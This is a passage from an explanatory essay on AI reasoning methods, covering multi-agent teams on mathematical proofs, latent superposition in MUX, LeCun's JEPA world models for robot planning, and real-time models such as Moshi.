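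Better evidence that communication helps on hard problems comes from agents, which are language models that run programs and use other tools for hours or days. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder for notes and results, but no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a team of *k* agents solved as many tasks as 4*k* agents working alone, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could, which more independent attempts wouldn't achieve.

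On two research problems, agents working as a team beat both the best agent working alone and the previous best result. At packing irregular shapes, a team of four scored 0.922, while the best of four working alone scored 0.893 and the previous record was 0.894. The other task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best lone agent's and 2,461 for the best one made by people.

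Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when the agents can't measure their progress clearly. Even the largest team on ARC-AGI-3, 33 copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved only about 8 per cent of the public tasks, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on that benchmark. The two tests may have differed in their details, but the gap is too large for that to matter much, and it shows that the team of weaker models was no substitute for a better model.

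### Several continuations in one vector

Superposition promises the benefits of parallel search without any extra streams. The best recent evidence for it comes from Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*. Like Coconut, their method replaces written steps with hidden states, but it also specifies what each hidden state should represent:

1. Cut a written solution into short spans, for example one calculation each.
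2. Give every token in a span a weight. Each weight is nine-tenths of the one before, and together they add up to 1.
3. If a token occurs more than once, add its weights together.
4. Train the latent step so that, if the network turned it into probabilities for the next word, those probabilities would match the weights.

The model also learns to give the correct answer after its latent steps, as in Coconut.

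In the span "3 + 3 = 6", the five positions have weights of 0.244, 0.220, 0.198, 0.178 and 0.160. The token "3" is in the first and third positions, so its total weight is 0.442. No other set of positions adds up to 0.442, which means the whole span can be worked out from the totals. With equal weights, "3" would total 0.4 wherever it appeared, and the vector for "3 + 3 = 6" would be identical to the one for "3 + 6 = 3".

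Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that this kind of recovery always works for suitable weights. In practice, the order matters only slightly. A model with a billion parameters solved 57.2 per cent of grade-school maths problems with shrinking weights and still solved 54.2 per cent with equal weights, probably because the order of a short calculation is usually easy to guess.

MUX did better than the other latent methods in all 32 comparisons on maths problems, and better than written reasoning in 15. On problems like those in training, written reasoning usually did better than MUX. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.7 per cent of them in writing and 68.1 per cent with MUX. On a different set of word problems, MUX led by 80.1 to 73.1 per cent. But each vector holds successive words of one solution, so these results show a model compressing a single train of thought rather than following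 several.

Only the search problems test whether a vector can hold alternatives. In one of them, the model gets a list of whole numbers and has to put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 3, 5 and 7, the best choice is 3 + 5 − 7 = 1. There are two possible totals after the first number (3 and −3), four after the second (8, 2, −2 and −8) and eight after the third. MUX trains each latent step to represent all the new totals at once, with equal weight. Suleymanzade and colleagues allowed only as many latent steps as there were numbers, which is too few to try the combinations one at a time.

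| Method | Smallest total | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written steps | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| CoT2, another latent method | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

In the Game of 24, the model gets five cards numbered from 1 to 5 and has to say whether adding, subtracting and multiplying them from left to right can give 24.

Suleymanzade and colleagues take these results as direct confirmation that the model explores several possibilities in superposition. That is plausible, since MUX did best on the problems where superposition should help most. They also prove that suitable vectors exist for this kind of search, but not that training finds them. The comparison lacks a model with placeholder tokens, the control that accounted for most of Coconut's advantage on chain puzzles. A model with no intermediate steps already gets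 about 70 per cent of the answers right, so part of the remaining gain could come from better training rather than parallel search.

Even if the vectors do hold alternatives, this would be hard to extend to ordinary reasoning. Each alternative here is a single number, but a plan also depends on the order of its words. A mix of "sell the car and keep the house" and "sell the house and keep the car" would have the same share of each word as either plan alone, unless the weights also recorded the order. The number of alternatives can also double at every step, so twenty numbers can have more than a million possible totals, which exceeds the size of any vocabulary mentioned so far. Related methods, such as *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) and the blended steps that Koriagin and colleagues tested, branch and merge within individual tokens. They avoid long lists of alternatives but also follow fewer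 of them.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published cases of parallel thought are in mathematics. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that they can when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

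OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to the problem from other work.

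The groups worked separately at first, which kept their ideas varied. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others. One group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI has explained how it divided the work between groups, but not how the 10,000 agents divided it among themselves.

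The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. If the group of 10,000 agents produced nearly all of this, each agent on average wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour. That is 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the writing was probably each agent's own reasoning and code rather than conversation. At the same speed, one agent would have needed about 100 years to write as much.

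It's unclear whether one agent would have found the proof in 100 years, or whether finding it in four days required 10,000 agents. OpenAI hasn't reported a run with a smaller team, and the model was much stronger than Astra and improved during the run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", so a proper comparison would be expensive.

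The agents' proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied that their work had influenced its proof but accepted that the methods were similar, Scientific American reports.

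### Dividing up a proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but nobody had translated the whole proof into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of agents running a Claude model divided up this work and finished it in 11 days. They wrote about six billion tokens, and the finished proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

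The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, designed around a simple idea: a theorem's statement is kept apart from its proof. The work then goes like this:

1. An agent posts a statement in Lean, without a proof.
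2. If the statement is too hard to prove in one go, an agent writes a proof that relies on several smaller statements, and posts any of those that are new.
3. Other agents pick unproved statements from the list and work on them at the same time.
4. Lean checks that each proof matches its statement. Once all the smaller statements have proofs, the larger one is proved too.

An agent can use a theorem as soon as it has the statement, even if nobody has proved it yet, and never has to read the proof. This lets agents work without interfering with each other. In earlier projects, agents edited shared files, so a change to one file could force the computer to recheck everything that depended on it. All changes had to go through a single queue, which became the bottleneck.

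Lean can't determine whether an unproved statement is worth working on, so the agents also relied on each other. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. In one case, an agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another saw that the proof needed a major theorem expected to take months. The second train of thought corrected the first, even though both came from the same model.

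Su and colleagues expected proof writing to gain little from parallel streams because they considered it inherently sequential. They are probably right about a single short argument, where each line follows from the one before. But the Fermat project shows that a long proof needn't be written sequentially, because agents can agree on the intermediate statements first and then prove them in any order.

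Anthropic later repeated the project with one agent leading 999 others. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster, with a third of the tokens. Instead of Prove2Me, they used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes, and submitted their proofs to a shared collection of files. But they had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the first project, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the larger team.

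Both problems suit large teams unusually well. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and the Fermat agents also had a known route to follow. A public project on P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, can use Lean but has no known route. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports what the project's agents had produced after about 20 hours in November 2026. Maier argues that this output does not show the answer is any closer. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help settle the question, so this is the kind of problem on which Park and colleagues found that communication may not help.

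Clear divisions also make cooperation easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a definite request and getting a definite result. A Lean statement is about as definite as such a request can be. The paper also reports that agents do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

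### Whether parallel thinking needs fewer words

So far, systems that think in parallel have mostly done so by writing more text, whether in independent attempts, branches or linked streams. The Navier–Stokes agents produced 130 billion tokens. Anthropic's published excerpts from the Fermat project are English sentences full of mathematical symbols, with interjections such as "Hmm".

The amount of text doesn't show that words are necessary, though. The number of trains of thought and the medium they run in are separate choices. A developer could have ten copies of a Coconut model reason in hidden states and compare only their final answers.

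Linked streams already share more than words. When one stream reads another, the network looks up the internal numbers it stored for that stream, not just the tokens. These numbers include some results of computation that the text doesn't state, although the network could recompute them from the text. The streams still have to write tokens, because without them the network would have nothing to store. *Octopus* (2026) uses the same kind of shared memory to let branches of one model work together.

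MUX depends on language in a different way. Each of its latent steps represents a mixture of vocabulary entries rather than a single word, and in the maths experiments the model learned to match these steps to written solutions. In the search problems, the entries stood for numbers, so the model could follow several possibilities at once without using English. This is the clearest case here of parallel thought without natural language, though it comes from small puzzles.

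Large teams have more reason to keep using language. On Prove2Me, agents combine results in formal notation, and Lean determines what the project accepts. But every theorem also has an English description, which agents use to find results they can reuse, and every proof comes with an explanation. Nobody has tested whether a team could do as well without the English descriptions. But an agent that joins late can read a theorem and its description, and a checker can't verify a hidden state. Words therefore seem easier to replace within a single train of thought than where many agents have to check and reuse each other's results.

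## World models that predict what happens next

When the Fermat agents made a mistake, Lean rejected it and they tried again. A robot that knocks a vase off a table can't try again, so it should predict what a movement will do before making it. An instruction like "move the cup carefully around the vase" leaves out nearly everything the robot would have to calculate. LeCun proposes replacing language models with world models, which would make these predictions.

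### State, action and outcome

A world model is a function that takes the present state of something and an action, and returns the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, and *z*ₜ is whatever else affects the outcome but can't be known in advance. If a robot is pushing a cup across a table, the state might be the positions of the cup and the robot's hand, the action a 10-centimetre push to the right, and the unknown factor how slippery the table is. Running the function with several values of *z* gives several possible outcomes. LeCun traces the idea to methods engineers developed for optimal control in the early 1960s.

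Given a particular glass held at a certain height above a certain floor, a world model would predict the glass's state half a second after the hand opens. Knowing a general fact, such as that glass breaks when dropped, isn't enough to make that prediction. A video generator that can't take an action as input also falls short, even if it produces a convincing clip of a breaking glass, because nobody can use it to compare two actions.

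People use the term "world model" inconsistently, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has complained. In *Atlas* (2026), Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs applies it to a system that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. LeCun's slides list video generators, simulators and digital twins among the things a world model should *not* be. By the definition above, a video generator that also takes actions as input counts as a world model, even though LeCun thinks it is a bad way to build one.

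### Planning as a search

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 40 centimetres to the right, and a vase stands halfway along the direct line. The designers write a cost function that adds the cup's final distance from the target, in centimetres, to 100 times the share of predictions in which the cup hits the vase. For each candidate plan, a program runs the world model ten times with different values of *z*, which could represent how far the cup slides after each push.

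| Plan | Predicted distance from target | Predictions in which the cup hits the vase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 cm | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| Narrow detour | 0 cm | 2 of 10 | 20 |
| Wide detour | 5 cm | 0 of 10 | 5 |
| Stay put | 40 cm | 0 of 10 | 40 |

The program chooses the wide detour, although it ends slightly short of the target. The detour follows from the program's predictions and how it scores them, so nobody had to teach the robot to go round vases. If someone takes the vase away, the program will choose the straight line without new training. This is why LeCun expects such systems to handle tasks they have never practised.

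A real planner can't list every plan. With 100 possible movements at each step, there are a million plans of three steps and 10⁴⁰ plans of twenty. Many of the systems below therefore use a sampling procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random.
2. Use the world model to predict where each one leads, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the best few and draw new sequences that resemble them.
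4. Repeat this several times, then carry out only the first action or the first few.
5. Observe the new state and plan again from there.

Planning again after each action, which is called model predictive control, limits the harm from bad predictions. Errors still accumulate within each plan, because the model bases each prediction on the one before. LeCun makes the same complaint about language models. Looking at the table again corrects the errors made so far, but a plan of a thousand movements still needs predictions a thousand steps ahead.

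His proposed solution is to plan at several levels. In an example on his slides, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top-level plan, based on coarse predictions, is to go to the airport and catch a plane. At the next level, the goal is to reach the airport, and the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. This continues down to individual movements, so each level only has to plan a few steps ahead. People seem to plan like this, but the robot systems described below mostly don't yet.

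### Predicting the picture

The most direct way to train a world model on video is to have it predict the next frame, but LeCun thinks this is a mistake. According to The Next Web, he said at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 that when a camera pans across a room, the model can't know what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average.

The blur comes from averaging over possible futures. Suppose a white ball on a black floor is equally likely to roll left or right, and training penalises the squared error of each pixel. A pixel on the left-hand path will be white (1) half the time and black (0) half the time, so a guess of 0.5 minimises the expected error. The network therefore predicts two grey balls, one on each path, even though there is only ever one white ball.

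Modern generators largely avoid blurry predictions by drawing one possible future at random instead of predicting the average. The argument about blur is therefore weaker than when LeCun and colleagues published on it in 2016. LeCun also argues that a model that has to produce every leaf and blade of grass uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter to any plan, and this argument still applies.

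Google DeepMind has two well-known systems of this kind. Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move around in. Dreamer 4 predicts what happens next in the video game Minecraft, and its developers use the predictions to train a policy rather than to plan. The policy is a network that goes straight from what is on the screen to an action, and it practises inside the predicted game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after training only on recordings, without playing the real game. Once trained, such a policy can act without the world model, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel*.

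Rehearsal would be even more useful for robots, since practice in the real world is slow and breaks things. In *Import AI 433*, Clark (2025) describes Ctrl-World, a world model from Stanford and Tsinghua in which robots rehearse tasks. The rehearsals also serve as extra training data.

World Labs' Atlas, released in September 2026, is among the most visually impressive generators. It produces up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path that the user chooses, and it beats specialised systems at reconstructing real scenes in three dimensions from photographs. But accurate camera control is weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of a push, because a camera can move through a room without changing anything in it.

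### Predicting a representation

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns each frame into a vector, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the vector of the next frame instead of its pixels. The encoder can leave out the position of every leaf, so the predictor never has to guess it. If *s*ₜ is the encoder's vector for frame *t*, the prediction loss in Maes and colleagues' version is

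*L* = ‖Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *s*ₜ₊₁‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one. Training adjusts both networks to make it small.

On its own, this loss can reach zero without the model learning anything useful. If the encoder gives every frame the same vector, say all zeros, the predictor can always output zeros and be correct. The planner then can't distinguish a cup in the sink from a cup in pieces on the floor. Researchers call this collapse. It doesn't affect pixel prediction, because the targets there are fixed frames, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

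One way to prevent collapse is to compute the targets with a second copy of the encoder, as in V-JEPA, the version for video that LeCun's group developed at Meta. Training never adjusts this copy directly. Its parameters are a running average of the main encoder's, so they change slowly. The method works well in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is limited.

Their own system, LeWorldModel, adds a penalty called SIGReg to the loss:

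*L* + 0.1 × SIGReg.

To calculate the penalty, the program projects the vectors for a batch of frames onto 1,024 random directions, which gives one list of numbers per direction. It then tests how far each list departs from a standard bell curve. If every frame had the same vector, all the numbers in a list would be equal, so the penalty would be large. By a theorem from 1936, vectors that match the bell curve in every direction also match its multidimensional version.

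Other researchers avoid the problem by using a pretrained encoder and keeping it fixed. *Rethinking JEPA* describes a hybrid in which one network first learns to reconstruct pixels, and a second then learns to predict the first one's vectors. The resulting encoders did better than V-JEPA 2's on a range of video tests, which counts against LeCun's advice to abandon generative models. But a study of what video models represent internally, cited in the 2026 review *From Generation to Simulation*, found that training on prediction rather than reconstruction makes their vectors informative about actions.

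The two routes overlap more than the debate suggests, because many video generators also compress frames into vectors and predict those. The difference is that a generator's vectors must contain enough information to redraw the frames.

The best-known JEPAs also lack the unknown factor *z*. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that V-JEPA predicts one outcome and proposes a version that predicts a range of them, though according to the review this has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments. A single prediction is fine when the uncertain details are leaves, since the encoder can drop them. It's a serious problem when the uncertain detail is whether an approaching car will stop, because the encoder can't drop that and the predictor may settle somewhere between the two possibilities, as with the two grey balls.

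### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) report what is still the most informative test of the JEPA route on real robots. They trained the model in two stages. In the first, an encoder with a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The program hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict the vectors of those parts from the visible parts. The videos came with no record of anyone's actions, so the result wasn't yet a world model in the sense defined above.

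In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Alongside each frame, the predictor received seven numbers for the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand, and seven more for how these values were about to change. The recordings had no labels for the robot's task or whether it succeeded.

The team then tried the model, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. People set each goal with a photograph. A plan scored better when the vectors the model predicted were closer to the vectors of the photograph. The team also tested Octo for comparison, a robot model that learns by imitating recorded movements and doesn't plan. Each figure below is an average over ten attempts in each laboratory.

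| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo had already learned from over a million recorded movements when Assran and colleagues trained it further on the same robot video that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from. So planning with a world model did much better here with far less robot data. But the numbers are noisy. The arm succeeded more often at placing cups than at grasping them, although it has to grasp a cup before it can place it.

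The team also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. They gave Cosmos the robot data too and planned with it in the same way. In the one laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos reached a position 80 per cent of the time but never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2-AC placed 80 per cent of cups and 50 per cent of boxes.

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and made 800 predictions in that time, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and made 8,000. That is 0.3 seconds per prediction for Cosmos and 0.002 for V-JEPA 2-AC, a factor of 150. Some of this difference is due to size, since Cosmos has 7 billion parameters. The team also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so people with more practice might get better results from it. Still, speed matters a great deal to a planner that compares hundreds of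 futures, and the difference supports LeCun's argument about wasted detail.

People did part of the work in these tests. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the robot three photographs in order, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. Choosing these steps is the higher-level planning that LeCun wants the system to do itself. The researchers also had to try camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

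### What has improved since

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) improved the grasping rate on real robots by 20 percentage points. The main change was to have the network also predict vectors for the visible parts of a clip, which forces it to record more precisely where things are. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), earlier models judged depth poorly, so robots closed their grippers too early or opened them on the way.

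Video still doesn't capture what contact feels like. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) describes a model trained on videos of hands holding objects, with a small amount of touch data. A robot planner using the model's features grasped and lifted the object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 when it used features from V-JEPA 2.1. On another task, the scores were 42 and 23. The data-volume argument counts only what reaches a child's eyes, but results like these suggest that the other senses matter too.

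Smaller models have made planning much faster. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, 48 times as fast as a comparable system built on a large image model. To check what it had learned about physics, Maes and colleagues used a linear probe on its vectors in a simulated block-pushing task. The probe predicted the block's position almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) and its angle fairly well (0.90).

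They then measured the model's prediction error when something strange happened. The error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but rose less, and not by a statistically significant amount, when an object changed colour. So the model responds more to physically impossible events than to odd-looking ones, as a planner should. But it did worse than older methods on the simplest test, a dot moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple world varies in too few ways to fit the bell curve that SIGReg imposes.

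By November 2026, scores on these small simulated tasks were close to the maximum. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5 per cent on four of them, the same kinds of task that LeWorldModel was tested on. Success fell to 73.8 per cent on a new benchmark in which conditions change in ways the training data didn't cover. That drop is a better guide to the state of the field than the 96.5 per cent, because world models are supposed to be good at coping with new situations.

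Long tasks also remain hard. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one network both to predict outcomes and to propose sensible actions, so the search doesn't start from random movements. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, the success rate rose from 28.6 per cent with earlier JEPAs to 89.7 per cent. On long tasks it rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent, so more than half of attempts still failed.

### LeCun's six modules

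A world model can't do anything by itself. In 2022, LeCun proposed a complete design in which it is one of six modules, described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). Applied to the robot with the cup, they would work as follows:

- The *configurator* receives the task and sets up the other modules for it, for instance by having perception attend to cups and vases and ignore the wallpaper.
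- *Perception* estimates the present state from the cameras and other sensors.
- The *world model* fills in what the sensors miss, such as the far side of the vase, and predicts what will follow from a series of actions.
- The *cost* module gives each state a single number for how bad it is. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers and never learns. It covers things like damage to the robot and broken rules. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the planner needn't simulate everything to the end.
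- The *actor* proposes series of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost.
- *Short-term memory* keeps track of present and predicted states and their costs.

None of the six modules is for language. People could still use language to give the configurator its task, and Assran and colleagues say that it would often be more natural to give a robot its goals in words than in photographs. If the design worked, language would be a small part of a general intelligence, used mainly to communicate with people. Fedorenko and colleagues give language a similar role in the human brain.

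Researchers have built only part of this design. V-JEPA 2-AC has perception, a world model, a simple actor, and a cost function that measures only the distance to a photograph, but it has no configurator or critic. Meta AI wrote in 2022 that it was still undecided how to train the critic, build the configurator and use the memory. A robot would need those parts to decide what to do next in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

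LeCun's company AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). On its website, the company promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. LeCun expects the first uses to be industrial. His slides mention jet engines, which each have more than a thousand sensors. A world model might learn to predict an engine's behaviour from its sensor readings.

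AMI has shown little of its own work so far. LeCun said at the RAISE Summit that its video models can already detect impossible events on screen, according to The Next Web. But most of the published evidence for JEPA comes from his former team at Meta or from universities, including LeWorldModel, which he co-wrote as a professor at New York University. In September 2026, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. That is normal for a company less than a year old, but it means the claim that JEPA leads to human-level AI rests on argument and small demonstrations.

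### Who decides what counts as a cost

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the design doesn't specify how to give the cost module goals that people would want it to have. The actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so its behavior depends on how that module defines cost. For the cup, the cost is easy to write down as a distance and a penalty for collisions, but nobody knows how to write a formula for being considerate. Simple attempts go badly wrong. A cost on human pain, for example, would be lowest if everyone were unconscious.

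LeCun's answer is to add guardrails, which are penalties that the planner applies to every predicted state, so that it prefers plans that follow the rules to plans that break them. Because the designers fix these penalties in advance, the system can't learn to ignore them. He presents this as a reason to think that such systems would be controllable and safe.

This is an advantage for rules that can be stated and measured. "Keep the knife at least 30 centimetres from any person" is a good guardrail, and the program can check it before the robot moves. But the program is checking a prediction, which leaves out some details by design. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the pictures showed the overall scene correctly but partly lost details such as the angle of the robot's hand. A guardrail about the angle of a knife would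 therefore be unreliable in that model.

The search can make this worse. If the world model wrongly predicts that one plan in 800 will miss the vase, that plan may have the lowest cost, and the planner will choose it because of the mistake. The critic is also learned, so fixing the intrinsic cost doesn't guarantee the system will judge long-term consequences correctly.

Guardrails therefore don't resolve Byrnes's question about where the goals come from, because they only limit how the system pursues them. Language models have a version of this problem too, but their training text at least contains a huge amount about what people value and object to, much of which would be hard to learn from video or an engine's sensors. A system built on LeCun's design might need language to learn what people value, even if it never used words to plan a movement.

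### What a world model adds to a language model

Agents built on language models can predict some effects of their actions. A coding agent can write "if I rename this function, two other files will break" before editing any code, which predicts an outcome from a state and an action. LeCun's claim, in his slides, that such agents have no way to imagine the effects of their actions is therefore too strong. The important question is how much a separate predictor adds, and on which tasks.

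Assran and colleagues directly compared V-JEPA 2 with PlausiVL, a system built on a language model with about eight times as many parameters. Each system had to predict from cooking videos what the person would do one second later, with five guesses from a list of 3,568 actions such as "wash sink". V-JEPA 2's guesses included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for PlausiVL. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million parameters, scored 32.7 per cent. However, PlausiVL dates from 2024, and language models have improved enormously since then. The task also involves predicting what someone else will do, which is easier to learn from video than the effects of one's own actions.

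For robots, researchers mostly combine the two. Many current robot models start from a language model that can also process images, and learn to output movements. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that giving such a model V-JEPA 2's vectors as an extra input raised its success rate by 7.4 per cent on a standard set of simulated tasks. On a real robot, the combined model did better than the original after training on a fifth as many demonstrations. These results show that learning to predict video helps with perception, but they don't show that searching through predicted futures helps, because the robot didn't use V-JEPA 2 to plan.

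*VLA-JEPA* (2026) goes further and trains a language-based robot model to predict future states as well. In ten attempts at picking up a banana, it succeeded about half the time, the same as π0.5, a leading robot model without this training. After a failed grasp, VLA-JEPA opened its gripper and tried again, apparently because it had also learned from videos of people, who often fumble and retry. π0.5 didn't, because nobody had demonstrated this in its training data. Ten attempts is very few, but people seldom write about trying again, so this is a plausible example of what video adds to text.

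Results were mixed in a larger set of simulated household tasks. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares a robot model built on V-JEPA's predictions with others, including NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which is built on a vision-language model. The V-JEPA version put a can in a drawer 86 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for GR00T. But it moved unfamiliar objects from a placemat to a bowl only 44 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for GR00T. Starting with a predictor already trained on video, rather than an untrained one, raised success at putting milk in a microwave from 52 to 68 per cent but lowered success at putting a bottle in a cabinet from 78 to 64 per cent. If poor prediction were the main limit on these robots, we would expect a more consistent gain.

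All of these comparisons involve watching or handling objects, and none includes a language model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. Developers haven't reported using a separate world model on the problems where the strongest language models did best in 2026, such as the Navier–Stokes proof. A proof does have states and actions, but Lean already computes the exact result of each step, so a learned predictor can add little. It could add more in physical situations, such as a wet floor, where no such checker exists.

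## Perceiving, thinking and acting at the same time

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement of the robot arm, which was acceptable because the cup stayed where it was. A robot that slips on a wet floor has well under a second to catch itself, so even the right movement is useless if it comes two seconds later. A system works in real time if it responds before a deadline set by outside events, while new input keeps arriving.

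A typical chatbot takes in nothing until the user sends a message, and then nothing new until it has finished its answer. According to *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 announcement from the American AI company Thinking Machines, a model's "perception freezes" while it writes.

A model that generates one token at a time could still take in new information while it responds. Between any two forward passes, a program could add whatever has just arrived to the model's input, and the next token could depend on it. Most chatbots can't make good use of such input because their developers trained them on conversations in which the two sides alternate. With different training, Su and colleagues' linked streams began solving a question while it was still arriving.

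### Sixty metres per plan

Suppose a language model drives a car and writes 50 tokens a second. A plan of 200 tokens takes

200 / 50 = 4 seconds,

and a car at 15 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time. If a child runs into the road one second after the model starts writing, the model won't receive the picture until three seconds later, when the car has gone another 45 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes a further 16 metres, so the car needs at least 61 metres to stop.

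Writing ten times faster would cut the 60 metres to 6. But developers also want models to reason for longer, and a plan of 2,000 tokens would bring the distance back to 60.

A better solution is to put a small, fast network underneath the planner. It reads the cameras 200 times a second and can steer and brake without generating any text. If the brakes engage 50 milliseconds after the cameras capture an image, the car travels 0.75 metres before it starts to slow down and stops after about 17 metres in total. Meanwhile, the planner can keep writing about which exit to take.

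The planner is still needed because the fast network can't work out that a closed bridge calls for a different route. But every plan is based on the road as it was four seconds earlier, so it should contain instructions that will still be useful when they arrive, such as "take the next exit", and leave corrections such as "steer two degrees left" to the fast network.

### Moshi, which listens while it talks

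Conversation requires quick responses too. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) cites an average gap of 230 milliseconds between speakers across ten languages, enough time for a model to generate 11 tokens at 50 a second. People also talk over each other for 10 to 20 per cent of their speaking time.

Older voice assistants passed each turn through a chain of programs. One detected that the user had stopped speaking, a second transcribed the speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a final program read it aloud. The delays added up to several seconds, and the transcript left out the user's tone of voice. Moshi, from the French research laboratory Kyutai, replaced the chain with a model that listens and talks at the same time (full-duplex speech).

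Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame it predicts 17 tokens:

- one text token, for the word that Moshi is saying
- eight audio tokens for Moshi's own voice, of which the first mainly carries the content and the others carry the sound
- eight audio tokens for the user's voice.

During a conversation, the program replaces Moshi's predictions of the user's audio with the microphone input. When Moshi is silent, its audio tokens represent near-silence and its text tokens are padding. The model therefore doesn't need to track turns, and it receives the user's voice even while it is talking.

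This comes to more than 200 tokens a second, too many for a large network to generate one by one. The main network, with 7 billion parameters, runs only once per frame, and a much smaller network fills in the individual tokens. Kyutai (2024) notes that 12.5 runs a second are few enough for a laptop. The shortest possible delay is 160 milliseconds, one frame to take in the sound and another because most of the audio tokens lag a frame behind. In practice the delay is about 200 milliseconds.

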